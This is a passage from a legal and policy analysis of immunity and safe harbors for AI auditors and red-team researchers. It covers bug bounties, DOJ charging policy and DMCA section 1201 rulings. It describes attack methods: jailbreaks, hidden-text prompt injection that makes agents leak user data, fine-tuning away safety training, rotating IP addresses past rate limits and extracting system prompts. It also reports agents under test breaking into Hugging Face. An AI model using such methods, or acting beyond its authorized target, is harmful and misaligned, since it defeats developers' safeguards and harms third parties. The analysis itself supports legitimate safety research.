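Congress could avoid these difficulties by writing the protection into a statute. It did so for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of public companies and is legally a private nonprofit. Under 15 USC 7215, part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, PCAOB employees who carry out investigations have the same immunity from civil claims as federal employees in similar circumstances. The section does not give this immunity to the accounting firms the board supervises. The board can suspend them and, for intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent violations, fine them up to $15 million before inflation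 adjustments. The section is therefore a precedent for protecting the staff of an AI audit oversight board, but not the auditors it oversees.

### Court-appointed experts and hospital reviewers

Courts often ask psychologists to evaluate families in custody disputes. In *Ashmore v. Lewis* (2013), a New York appeals court upheld the dismissal of a negligence and malpractice suit against one such evaluator. The Alaska Supreme Court observed that courts had, with "virtual uniformity", given absolute immunity to people in similar roles. In *Lavit v. Superior Court* (1992), an Arizona court agreed to consider a court-appointed psychologist's immunity claim before trial, because a trial would destroy the benefit of immunity.

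Like AI auditors, these evaluators are private professionals who give an independent opinion to people who may resent it. But a judge appoints them, and a parent who thinks the evaluator is wrong can challenge the opinion in the same case. Their immunity does not cover acts beyond the appointment. An expert hired by one side has less protection. A Colorado appeals court refused this type of immunity to a doctor who had examined a patient for an insurance company, because the insurer was free to use or ignore the opinion. A contracted auditor's client is often free to do the same.

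The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 is a closer model. It protects doctors who review a colleague's competence for a hospital or professional body. A bad review can end a career, and the colleague may sue, sometimes claiming that the reviewers wanted to eliminate a competitor. The act bars most claims for damages if the reviewers:

- reasonably believed that they were improving the quality of care;
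- made a reasonable effort to find the facts;
- gave the doctor adequate notice and a fair hearing;
- reasonably believed that the facts justified what they did.

Courts presume that reviewers met these standards, so the doctor must show that they did not. People who give reviewers information also have protection, unless they knew it was false. The act does not bar civil rights claims. A doctor who sues frivolously or in bad faith may have to pay the reviewers' legal fees.

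This law suits AI auditing better than official immunity does, because it covers private people and the kinds of commercial claims a company might bring. But federal appeals courts have read it as protection from damages rather than from trial, so reviewers may still have to go through a trial. In 2004, a jury awarded the Dallas cardiologist Lawrence Poliner more than $360 million against a hospital and reviewing doctors who had restricted his practice. The trial judge reduced the award, and in 2008 an appeals court held that the act barred it entirely.

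The comparison with hospital reviewers is also weaker because they must hear the doctor's side before they act, while an uninvited researcher may publish without contacting the company. Requiring researchers to send the company their findings before publication would partly make up for this difference.

### The argument for immunity

The case for immunity depends on four claims: that outsiders find problems companies miss or hide, that legal threats stop some outsiders from looking, that ordinary legal defenses come too late to help, and that conditions on immunity can exclude people who would abuse it.

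There is good evidence that outsiders find problems companies miss or hide. Besides the facial recognition audits, Raji and colleagues point to repeated outside audits of Facebook, which found that its job and housing advertising still discriminated after the company had said this would stop. They also describe reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. But these are selected successes, and the outsiders did this work without immunity. The argument for immunity would have to include evidence that it would lead to more such work.

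For uninvited researchers, that evidence comes mainly from social media, and there is little of it for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that contracted auditors may also be deterred. Audit firms are usually much smaller than AI developers, and a lawsuit could cost them far more than they earned from the audit. A company might sue, for example, if a critical report lowered its share price. Auditors might therefore turn down the riskiest systems, where an outside check would be most useful. This is plausible, but the paper gives no example of an auditor who turned down work for this reason. Several of its authors also work for organizations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the answer.

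Courts have long accepted that an ordinary defense can come too late. According to the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, the Supreme Court's view in *Wyatt* was that the lawsuit itself deters officials, even if they eventually win. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, for example, won quickly against X in the trial court but still has to defend the appeal.

In California and many other states, defendants can also use anti-SLAPP laws to seek quick dismissal of suits over their speech on public issues and to recover their legal fees. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used California's law. But some states have no such law, federal courts disagree about whether these laws apply in federal cases, and a company can try to avoid them by suing over how a researcher collected data.

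The hardest problem is combining early protection with conditions that exclude abuse. The Court wrote in *Filarsky* that an "uncertain immunity is little better than no immunity at all," and a good-faith condition can create that uncertainty. The company can deny that the researcher acted in good faith and demand years of emails to prove it. The researcher then bears much of the litigation cost that immunity was supposed to prevent.

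The Supreme Court faced this problem with government officials, and in *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982) it removed their motives from the test for qualified immunity because disputes over motive kept leading to trials. A law for AI auditors could likewise use conditions that a judge can check from a few documents, such as when the researcher reported the flaw, which accounts they used and how they stored the data. It could also presume compliance, as the 1986 health care law does, and allow an immediate appeal. The law would need to state the right to that appeal explicitly. In *GEO Group*, Kagan noted that the Court has sometimes declined to treat a rule as an immunity even though it barred a suit regardless of the merits.

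### Objections and conditions

Some companies worry that malicious users would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that criminals would not be protected, because protection would depend on obeying the law and following rules for reporting flaws, which a court could check afterward. They add that current restrictions mostly discourage honest researchers from studying the weaknesses that malicious users exploit.

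Having a court judge a researcher's motives afterwards works well for lawsuits, which move slowly. It works less well for account suspensions, because a company that sees someone asking for weapon designs has to act before any court can rule. Longpre and colleagues accept that a technical safe harbor may require someone to review researchers in advance, or at least after a suspension the researchers consider unfair, and suggest involving independent third parties.

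A broad immunity could also leave injured people without a remedy. Suppose an auditor carelessly approves a medical chatbot, and patients who rely on the audit are harmed. If one law protects the auditor and another protects the developer for having passed the audit, the patients may have nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues call this a "liability gap". A legislature could avoid much of this gap by blocking only the audited company's claims against the auditor. That would still protect the auditor from retaliation, which is the main reason for immunity.

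Leaks are harder to deal with because compensation cannot make information secret again. An auditor who has seen a model's internals or a company's security records could do great damage by accident, and immunity would remove one reason to be careful. Raji and colleagues propose that auditors lose their credentials for serious violations. This might deter a firm that needs credentials to stay in business, but it would not compensate anyone. It would also have no effect on uninvited researchers without credentials, though they usually have fewer secrets to leak.

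Brundage and colleagues reject blanket immunity and recommend targeted safe harbors, which governments or AI companies could create. They propose four principles:

- The safe harbor should protect good-faith testing under disclosed rules, modeled on those for reporting security flaws.
- Researchers should disclose flaws responsibly, avoid taking or misusing sensitive information, and avoid conduct that would independently break the law.
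- Protection should cover both legal claims and account suspensions.
- Researchers should have to show that they met the conditions, if necessary after a dispute has begun.

These principles do more to limit abuse of the safe harbor than to spare researchers the cost of a lawsuit. If researchers must prove compliance after a company has sued them, the safe harbor works much like an affirmative defense. Requiring the company to prove noncompliance would help, but it would also make the safe harbor easier to abuse.

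Two of the other conditions need careful drafting. A company that writes the testing rules could leave out whatever would embarrass it most, so it would be safer to base them on standards from an independent oversight body, an option Brundage and colleagues mention. The word "independently" also matters, because without it a company could defeat the safe harbor just by alleging that the test broke the CFAA, even if the safe harbor was meant to protect against such claims.

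### Four cases

A contracted auditor already has permission to test the system, so the main legal risk comes after the testing. The company might claim that a critical report breached a confidentiality clause, or someone who relied on a favorable report might sue for negligence. The contract can address the company's claims by stating what the auditor may disclose and by limiting damages. An indemnity from the company could cover claims by others, but it could compromise the auditor's independence. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has long taken the view that an accountant is not independent if a client agrees to cover the accountant's liability for negligence. Insurance that the auditor buys separately would be better, and people who relied on a careless audit could still sue the auditor.

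A vetted researcher's immunity depends on what they do for the regulator. Someone the regulator hires to help with an investigation has the strongest case for an official's immunity, and a statute like the PCAOB's could extend that protection beyond constitutional claims. The case is much weaker for a researcher approved to receive data for their own study, as under the EU's Digital Services Act, because they are not investigating for the regulator. A statute could still protect these researchers if they stay within the terms of their approval, just as court-appointed evaluators have immunity only within their appointments.

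For an uninvited researcher, the useful protections are a statutory safe harbor and a promise of protection from the company. The promise can come sooner because it needs no legislation, but companies with a lot to hide have little reason to make one. A statute would apply to those companies too. It should cover claims over false names, scraping and breaches of the terms of service, since a company can use such claims to punish a researcher for accurate findings.

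Suppose a researcher publishes thousands of chatbot answers to document a flaw, without noticing that one contains a stranger's name and medical diagnosis. The company's promise not to sue does not bind the stranger. Under the safe harbor that Brundage and colleagues propose, the researcher might keep protection from the company's claims, because accidental publication is not clearly "misuse", but the proposal does not make clear what would happen to the stranger's claim. Absolute immunity would defeat that claim even if the researcher had not tried to remove personal details. Under a standard like the one for hospital reviewers, protection would at least depend on whether the researcher took reasonable care.

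Insurance or an indemnity would serve both people better, because the stranger could recover damages without ruining the researcher. Tennessee similarly required the prison company in *Richardson* to insure against civil rights claims. But as Scalia objected, more claims mean higher premiums, which someone has to pay. A university might cover its professors, while a freelance journalist would probably need help from a publisher, a charity or a public fund.

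## Safe harbors offered by AI companies

Many software companies publish rules for people who look for security flaws, and promise not to punish anyone who follows them. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to extend this protection to research on any flaw in a model, including harmful answers that usage policies forbid people to seek. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI. Companies have since opened more channels for reporting model flaws, but their promises still mostly cover security and barely address account suspensions.

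### The two commitments

Longpre and colleagues drafted a legal commitment and a technical one. Under the legal commitment, a company promises not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its rules for reporting flaws. The company would:

- treat the research as authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and similar state laws;
- make no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) over getting past its safeguards;
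- waive any terms of service that forbid the research, for that research only;
- make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else sues.

Under the technical commitment, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and could not restrict a project because the results might hurt its interests. It would also arrange independent review of research proposals, offer a transparent appeal against suspensions, and reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalized. "Reasonable efforts" is a weaker promise than the legal one, because a company could suspend someone by mistake without breaking it.

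In return, researchers would test only the systems the company has listed and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid disrupting services or harming users. A company could defeat this arrangement by listing very little, so the proposal would cover any undesirable behavior of the system, including outputs the usage policy prohibits.

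Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the company not be the only judge of who acted in good faith. Protection would depend on what researchers did rather than who they are. A court could review their conduct if the company sued, and outside reviewers would handle account suspensions.

### Keeping companies from picking friendly researchers

Some AI companies already run access programs for outside researchers. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression from informal discussions that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get into its programs, and that applicants without connections might never hear back. They suggest two ways to reduce some of companies' control over who gets access.

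One option is to let universities, nonprofits or government bodies approve researchers. Each organization would have its own keys to the company's API, the interface through which software sends prompts to a model. It could admit researchers it trusted but would be responsible for any misuse. Meta and the University of Michigan had a similar arrangement for research on social media data. A company could still favor friendly organizations by accepting only a few partners, so the paper recommends that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing resources with researchers, help choose the partners.

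The other is a system of registration and appeals, which would work as follows:

1. Before testing, researchers register their names, institution, API key, timeline and research topics, including any that break the usage policy.
2. If the company's monitoring flags an account, staff look for it in the register. They may suspend an account that is not there.
3. For a registered account, staff check that the institution is a recognized one, that the violations match the research plan, and that the researcher has followed the reporting rules.
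4. If staff are still worried, they may suspend the account, but they then give their reasons to the institution or the researcher's supervisor.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who applies published criteria within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

This would probably stop most impostors, but it would also exclude some genuine researchers. Reid Southen, the artist whose accounts Midjourney suspended, might not qualify if auditors had to belong to a recognized institution. Registration would also let the company identify auditors' accounts and give them more cautious answers than the public receives. A researcher could detect this only by comparing those answers with answers from an unregistered account, which would have no protection.

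### What companies promised in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared seven developers in early 2024 and found that none had a full legal safe harbor for research beyond security. OpenAI came closest. After reading an early draft of the researchers' proposal, it extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though they found the scope unclear. Anthropic's safe harbor covered only security, while Meta's also covered some privacy flaws in its Llama 2 model, such as leaks of training data. Cohere allowed adversarial testing if researchers reported harmful outputs immediately, but made no explicit legal promise. Longpre and colleagues listed no safe harbor for Google, Inflection or Midjourney.

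The paper identifies an appeals process at only three of the seven companies: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. According to the paper, Midjourney also had the most known suspensions of researchers, so having an appeals process is little evidence that the process works well.

Researchers could avoid suspension by testing Llama 2, because Meta let people download the model and run it on their own computers. Running it locally is a practical substitute for a technical safe harbor, but it does not help researchers test a chatbot as the public uses it. Meta's license also ended a user's access if the model's outputs became part of intellectual property litigation.

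A larger survey suggests that the division between security and safety is common across the industry. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI risks. Where policies dealt with particular AI flaws, their coverage varied widely:

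| Type of flaw | How often policies accepted reports |
|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 90% |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in material a model reads) | 71% |
| Harmful or unsafe outputs | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 17% |

Safe harbor clauses appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the others. These clauses generally protect only research that follows the policy, so they offer little to someone studying jailbreaks if the policy excludes them.

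### Anthropic's and OpenAI's current programs

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Its bug bounty, which pays people who find security flaws, also excludes jailbreaks and harmful content. In the bounty's May 2026 rules, Anthropic promises not to sue over good-faith security research, but what counts as good faith is at its "sole determination", as it was in 2024. Anthropic invites people in both policies to report jailbreaks by email, but does not clearly promise that the testing behind those reports is allowed.

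Anthropic authorizes people it selects to research jailbreaks through a separate program, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. It offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many questions, if it draws out detailed information about biological threats. Participants get free access to a version of the latest model set aside for authorized red-teaming, which comes close to a technical safe harbor. But they must sign a nondisclosure agreement and need Anthropic's consent to publish a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

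OpenAI has separated legal protection from payment. In its July 2024 bounty rules, it refused to pay for jailbreaks, explaining that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". In the same rules, it promised safe harbor for research on model issues if the research complied with the policy. This separation is sensible because the difficulty of fixing a flaw doesn't justify suing the person who found it, even if it may justify not paying them.

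In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a public Safety Bug Bounty. It covers, among other things, attacks that hijack an AI agent through text planted by an outsider, if they work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI may consider other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the program follows the security bounty's rules with several additions, so the earlier safe harbor may extend to it.

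OpenAI also runs private programs for jailbreaks that could reveal dangerous biological information. It chooses the participants and requires a nondisclosure agreement. It also selects the members of its red-teaming network, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

Both companies give their clearest permission to attempt dangerous jailbreaks to testers whom they select and require to keep their findings confidential. These testers are closer to contracted auditors than to uninvited researchers. Their work can make a model safer, but the public may never learn what they found. Some of this secrecy is justified because a working method for extracting weapons information could help criminals. That reason is weaker once the company has fixed the flaw, and it does not apply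 to most tests for bias. Neither company's bounty is designed for a study showing that a chatbot gives worse advice to one ethnic group, which may involve no jailbreak and no single bug.

A later Stanford HAI policy brief by organizers of the open letter reports that Google's policies do not allow researchers to jailbreak Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security.

### HackerOne's standard promise

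HackerOne runs bug bounties for other companies, including Anthropic. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt. A company turns it on in its program settings and gets a badge on its HackerOne page. Only HackerOne's staff can then turn the safe harbor off.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* resembles the legal commitment that Longpre and colleagues drafted. A company that adopts it treats good-faith research as authorized, waives conflicting terms of service to a limited extent, and promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical safeguards. If someone else sues, the company will state, at the researcher's request, that the research was in good faith. The definition of good faith covers tests for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so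 it could include tests for bias. Researchers must try to avoid harm and use their findings mainly to promote safety or security. They may lose the protection if they withhold findings until the company pays or copy a model to build a competing product.

In its guidance, HackerOne advises companies not to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to accepted research practices. A company also may not withdraw protection retroactively. These terms are better for researchers than Anthropic's, but HackerOne names no independent person to settle disagreements.

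The standard promise has other gaps. Adopting it does not change which systems a program covers, so a company could display the badge while excluding its main chatbot. It applies to research "reported to us while this program is active", which may exclude a researcher who publishes without telling the company or finishes testing after the program has closed. It also does not commit the company to keeping researchers' accounts open. A researcher could argue that waiving the terms of service removes the grounds for a suspension, but the company has not promised to reverse suspensions.

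It is unclear how many AI developers have signed up. HackerOne's announcement named no adopters. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but the AI safe harbor field in Anthropic's bounty record from May 2026 is empty, which suggests that Anthropic had not adopted the safe harbor by then. Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks and reserves the sole right to decide what counts as good faith, which would fit poorly with the standard.

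### How far a company's permission reaches

Voluntary promises bind only the company that makes them, and the company can withdraw them. However, clear authorization from a system's owner undermines a prosecution for unauthorized access under the CFAA as well as a civil claim, even though the prosecutor has promised nothing. Authorization also gives partial protection under the DMCA, which defines circumvention as bypassing a protection without the copyright owner's authority. A developer can give that authority for its own software, but not for a novelist's book that the model reproduces.

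Permission also defeats the company's claim for breach of contract if it waives the relevant terms. Permission therefore removes the basis for several of the claims a researcher is most likely to face, but only if it covers what the researcher did. For example, permission from Anthropic to look for security flaws would not establish that it had authorized a jailbreak.

A company's permission does not protect auditors from other people's privacy claims, or from liability for tests that are illegal no matter who owns the system. Longpre and colleagues say that protecting auditors who run such tests may require a statute, or at least a policy statement from prosecutors.

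Third parties increasingly complicate safe harbors because AI agents act on other companies' websites. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether text hidden on a shopping site can make an agent send a user's address to a stranger. Only the agent's developer needs to consent if the researcher builds the site, but if the test uses a real retailer's site, the retailer may also object. OpenAI's safety bounty requires some tests of agents connected to outside tools to comply with third parties' terms, so the researcher may need permission from several companies.

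GitHub, which hosts software code, partly protects security researchers from legal threats by other companies. Before passing details of a flaw to another affected company, it gets that company to commit not to take legal action against the researcher. It shares the researcher's identity only with written permission. AI developers could do the same, but this would protect researchers only when the information goes through the developer.

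Long studies face the greatest risk that a company will withdraw its safe harbor before they end. Anthropic reserves the right to change its bounty policy at any time, though the old policy still applies to flaws that researchers have already reported. A researcher who is three months into a study and has reported nothing does not have that assurance. A better promise would protect all testing done before the change and give researchers time to finish work in progress.

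### Protecting accounts

A company can keep a promise not to sue researchers more easily than a promise not to suspend their accounts, because it decides to sue only occasionally. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day, which is too many to examine each at length before acting. Unless the company knows in advance which accounts belong to researchers, it will probably ban some of them by mistake.

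OpenAI made such a mistake in October 2026. It closed the account of a security researcher known as @log4j for "cyber abuse", cutting off a balance of about $500, according to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. The researcher had used OpenAI's service to help analyze the software in their own Samsung television. After a public outcry, OpenAI restored the account on the 11th day and apologized for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. The researcher was not testing OpenAI's model, so this was not retaliation against an auditor. But someone who was testing the model would probably have looked more suspicious, and a less prominent researcher might have had more trouble getting attention.

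The commitments would matter most to someone who loses access partway through a study. Suppose a university researcher is testing whether a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice about self-harm. The researcher plans to send 6,000 prompts over six weeks, but in the third week the company's monitoring flags the account and the company closes it.

If the company has made no safe harbor commitments, a banned researcher can ask for the account back, but the company may not have to explain the ban or reply by a deadline. Opening another account would increase the risk of a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The researcher could publish the results so far, but the company could dismiss them as incomplete and threaten to sue for breach of its terms. If access returns two months later, the company may have updated the model, and the old and new answers would no longer be comparable.

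With a promise like HackerOne's, the researcher could publish the partial results with much less risk of a lawsuit, provided the chatbot was in scope and they reported the findings while the program was active. They still could not finish the study unless the company chose to reopen the account.

Under the full system that Longpre and colleagues propose, the researcher would have registered the project and listed self-harm as a sensitive topic. Staff would see that the prompts matched the plan and should leave the account alone. If they suspended it anyway, an independent reviewer could order it restored within about 30 days. That delay would be acceptable for many studies, but not for one that had to compare answers over six consecutive weeks. The company would also need to keep the original model version available, which the proposed commitments do not require.

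A freelance journalist running the same test would still be covered by the legal promise, because it depends on conduct, but the company could refuse to exempt the journalist's account because no recognized institution had taken responsibility for the work. To keep testing, the journalist would have to find a university or nonprofit willing to do so.

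## Protections that governments give good-faith researchers

A company's promise covers only research the company is willing to allow. Governments can protect researchers without the company's agreement, but so far they have mostly protected people who look for security flaws. Someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias has much less protection. In the United States, the most helpful official statement for that person is an opinion that one law probably does not apply to them.

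### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022, the Department of Justice announced its policy against charging good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Under the definition that Legal News reprinted, a researcher must access a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, and must work in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the findings primarily to make devices or services of the same kind, or their users, safer.

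US prosecutors should drop a case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith security research, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022). Department of Justice prosecutors who want to bring a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act must also consult the department's computer crime section, according to iTnews' *'White hat' hackers no longer risk prosecution by the US*. This consultation gives specialists a chance to stop charges against good-faith researchers.

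Whether an AI test qualifies depends mainly on the meaning of "security flaw or vulnerability". A researcher who shows that hidden text on a web page can make an AI agent leak a user's files has found a security flaw in the ordinary sense, but one who shows that a chatbot suggests lower salaries to women probably has not. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists discrimination, inaccuracy, toxicity and synthetic intimate imagery among the problems that may fall outside existing protections for the same reason.

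Another part of the policy does more for bias researchers, and it applies whatever the researcher is studying. According to SC Magazine, the department will not bring "exceeds authorized access" cases based on a contract or policy that limited what the defendant could do with an account. A narrow exception covers rules that put particular files or accounts off limits altogether. The department gave creating fictional accounts on hiring and housing websites as an example of conduct that prosecutors should not charge, which is close to what Wilson and Mislove had planned in *Sandvig*.

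This protection no longer helps once the company clearly objects. Prosecutors treat access as unauthorized if it occurs after the person has received and understood a written order to stop. A bias researcher who continues after such an order would need the separate protection for security research, and might not qualify for it.

The definition also assumes that a person decides which system to test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the researcher-protection project disclose.io, pointed out that it makes little sense to ask whether an agent had permission when it had permission to test a different system. A researcher who uses agents to look for flaws could have the same problem. Prosecutors could find that the researcher meant well, but the researcher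 would find it harder to show that the work was designed to avoid harm.

The policy still appears to be in force. The department has archived its 2022 announcement, but in July 2026 *Policy Pulse* counted the policy among researchers' existing protections. A future attorney general could rewrite it without Congress's approval, and it has never bound state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' computer crime laws.

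### The request for an AI exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans bypassing digital locks, but every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban is preventing, or probably will prevent, lawful uses of copyrighted works. Security researchers already have an exemption.

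In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the US Copyright Office for another exemption, which would let people bypass the access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". HackerOne, the software group OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, asked the Office to include other harmful outputs and other kinds of AI. A group of academics, several of whom co-wrote the 2024 safe harbor paper, supported them. The academics preferred to call the work "trustworthiness" research, a term they considered broader and more familiar than "alignment".

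The opponents were a trade association of app developers, the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of entertainment companies. They objected that the wording was broad enough to cover Blu-ray players with AI features. They also argued that supporters had not identified any lock that researchers needed to break, and that the real obstacle was the terms of service, which the Copyright Office had no power to waive.

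Shira Perlmutter, the Register at the time, largely agreed with the last two points. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she called the research valuable and found that it probably infringed no copyright. She thought that even if it involved some copying, all four fair use factors would favor the researchers. But she recommended against an exemption because section 1201 was not the obstacle. The companies controlled the systems and could close researchers' accounts whatever copyright law allowed. Perlmutter quoted the safe harbor paper's own statement that legal protection alone would not prevent suspensions.

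Another problem with the supporters' draft was that it covered testing on a computer system only "with the authorization" of the system's owner or operator, a condition borrowed from the security exemption. This excluded researchers working without the company's permission, who were the only ones who needed an exemption. Dropping the condition would have covered them, but Perlmutter had "significant reservations" about authorizing people to use other companies' servers without a legal right to do so. She noted that answering large numbers of prompts costs money and that abuse might lead companies to cut back their free services.

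The Librarian of Congress adopted the Register of Copyrights' recommendation in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), which took effect on October 28, 2024.

### Testing methods that probably do not break section 1201

Perlmutter had to assess each of the researchers' methods to explain the refusal, and her conclusions are more useful to the researchers than the refusal suggests.

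| What the researcher does | Why section 1201 probably does not apply |
|---|---|
| Opens a new account after a ban, or breaks the terms while using a valid account | Someone who enters a valid password has passed the login check, not bypassed it; most trial courts have taken this view |
| Slows down a script to avoid a rate limit (a cap on how many requests a user can send) | The researcher is staying within the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do this |
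| Switches between internet addresses to avoid a rate limit | The limit does not work like a lock, because users need no key or process to get past it |
| Writes jailbreak prompts | The system appears to process them like any other prompt, and countless other prompts get through the same filters |
| Weakens a model's safety training by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples) | Harmless fine-tuning can weaken the safety training too, so that training is unlikely to count as an effective lock |

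Perlmutter had the least evidence about switching internet addresses. She said that finding these methods fell outside one law did not mean she approved of any of them. Breaking into a login system could still violate section 1201. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, breaking encryption for research unrelated to security would probably violate it too.

A court does not have to follow the Register's opinion. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, disagreed with part of it and supported an exemption. The NTIA agreed with her about accounts and rate limits, but thought that using a jailbreak to obtain a model's system prompt would be circumvention, because developers train models not to reveal it.

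Perlmutter's view of ordinary jailbreaks is persuasive, since a prompt that asks for a forbidden joke doesn't give access to any copyrighted work. NTIA has a better argument about system prompts, because a long system prompt might itself be copyrighted, and the jailbreak reveals it.

### The missing evidence of deterrence

Supporters said that section 1201 discouraged researchers, but they gave no example of a study abandoned because of it. The closest examples involved account closures. One team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreak tests partly because Baidu kept suspending accounts. The team also tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and reported no trouble.

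Supporters also cited Midjourney's bans of Reid Southen. Perlmutter noted that Southen had opened two more accounts and finished the project, and that there was no evidence that Midjourney had threatened a section 1201 claim. She also found no support for the safe harbor paper's statement that suspensions quickly cost researchers hundreds of dollars.

NTIA was willing to accept the academics' general statements that they feared liability. Perlmutter wanted stronger evidence that people had changed their plans out of fear of a section 1201 claim, because she thought such a claim would probably fail. She did not insist on threatened lawsuits or cease-and-desist letters as proof. She also worried that an exemption could do harm by implying that anyone outside its terms was breaking the law.

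Her demand for examples was reasonable but hard to meet. People who drop a project have nothing to publish, and may not want to describe a plan their lawyers thought risky. On the day the decision took effect, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told a workshop that real examples of deterred research would help the campaign for legal protection, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

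Supporters can now at least cite OpenEvidence's 2025 complaint against a competitor, which shows that a developer is willing to make a section 1201 claim over prompts.

The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next round of exemption reviews. It announced in *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which needs a fuller review. The security research exemption is among those on course for renewal, according to Gayed's *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (2026).

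The Office has sorted the remaining proposals into ten classes. The ones Gayed names include captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair, but not AI research. Petitions closed in August 2026, so anyone who missed the deadline will probably have to wait for the next round. Supporters must submit their evidence by December 7, 2026, and the last comments are due on March 22, 2027. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

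### Proposed laws

Congress could protect researchers from several kinds of claim at once. One model is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill on social media research that a group of senators from both parties introduced in 2022 and again in 2023. Researchers and journalists would face no civil or criminal liability for collecting data from a platform if they:

- used a recognized method, such as scraping, research accounts or data that users had donated;
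- meant to inform the public about a matter of public concern;
- took reasonable steps to protect users' privacy;
- took reasonable steps to avoid misleading users through the research accounts;
- did not materially burden the platform's operation.

A judge could check most of these conditions from the study's records. The bill would also have covered journalists, whom a law for accredited auditors might exclude. Congress did not pass it before the session ended in January 2025.

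The bill's safe harbor probably leaves out generative AI. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed this out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, and proposed extending the safe harbor to cover it. They reported that several companies had said they would not change their practices until the government made them. If so, the companies with the weakest promises are unlikely to improve them voluntarily. They acknowledged that an exemption from section 1201 would not be enough, since researchers could still face claims under the CFAA.

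Klyman and colleagues did not draft the extension, which would take more than adding the word "AI" to the bill. The listed methods suit someone who collects posts, so a company could argue that the safe harbor did not cover jailbreaking. Lawmakers would also have to decide when a large number of prompts becomes a burden, since the company pays to answer each one, and set a rule for answers that are dangerous to publish, such as working instructions for a weapon.

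Klyman and colleagues argue that testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. That claim is too strong. Some adversaries would find them, but a published jailbreak also helps people who could not have found it themselves. Klyman and colleagues make a better argument when they say that a safe harbor would protect only researchers who follow strict rules, which could include limits on what they publish.

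The memo does include a draft law for a smaller measure. In the defense authorization act for 2024, Congress told the Defense Department to set up a bug bounty for AI models that it was building into its operations. The draft would extend the bounty from security vulnerabilities to "unsafe model behaviors". That would create a government channel for reporting harmful answers, but only for models the department uses.

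In a February 2025 brief published by Stanford HAI, a team that included the same three researchers called a safe harbor a top priority for policymakers. But they described it as something for developers to adopt, which leaves open what a statute should require.

NTIA had been more cautious in March 2024. According to its *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), only a small minority of the people who commented on its AI accountability inquiry discussed safe harbors, and a number of them wanted one for researchers and perhaps for some auditors. NTIA called for thorough study of the options, with input from the people AI systems affect as well as those who would be protected. It also asked whether auditors should be liable to the public for faulty audits. Six months later it supported the section 1201 exemption, which would have protected researchers from one kind of claim without affecting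 an injured person's right to sue.

### Protections in other countries

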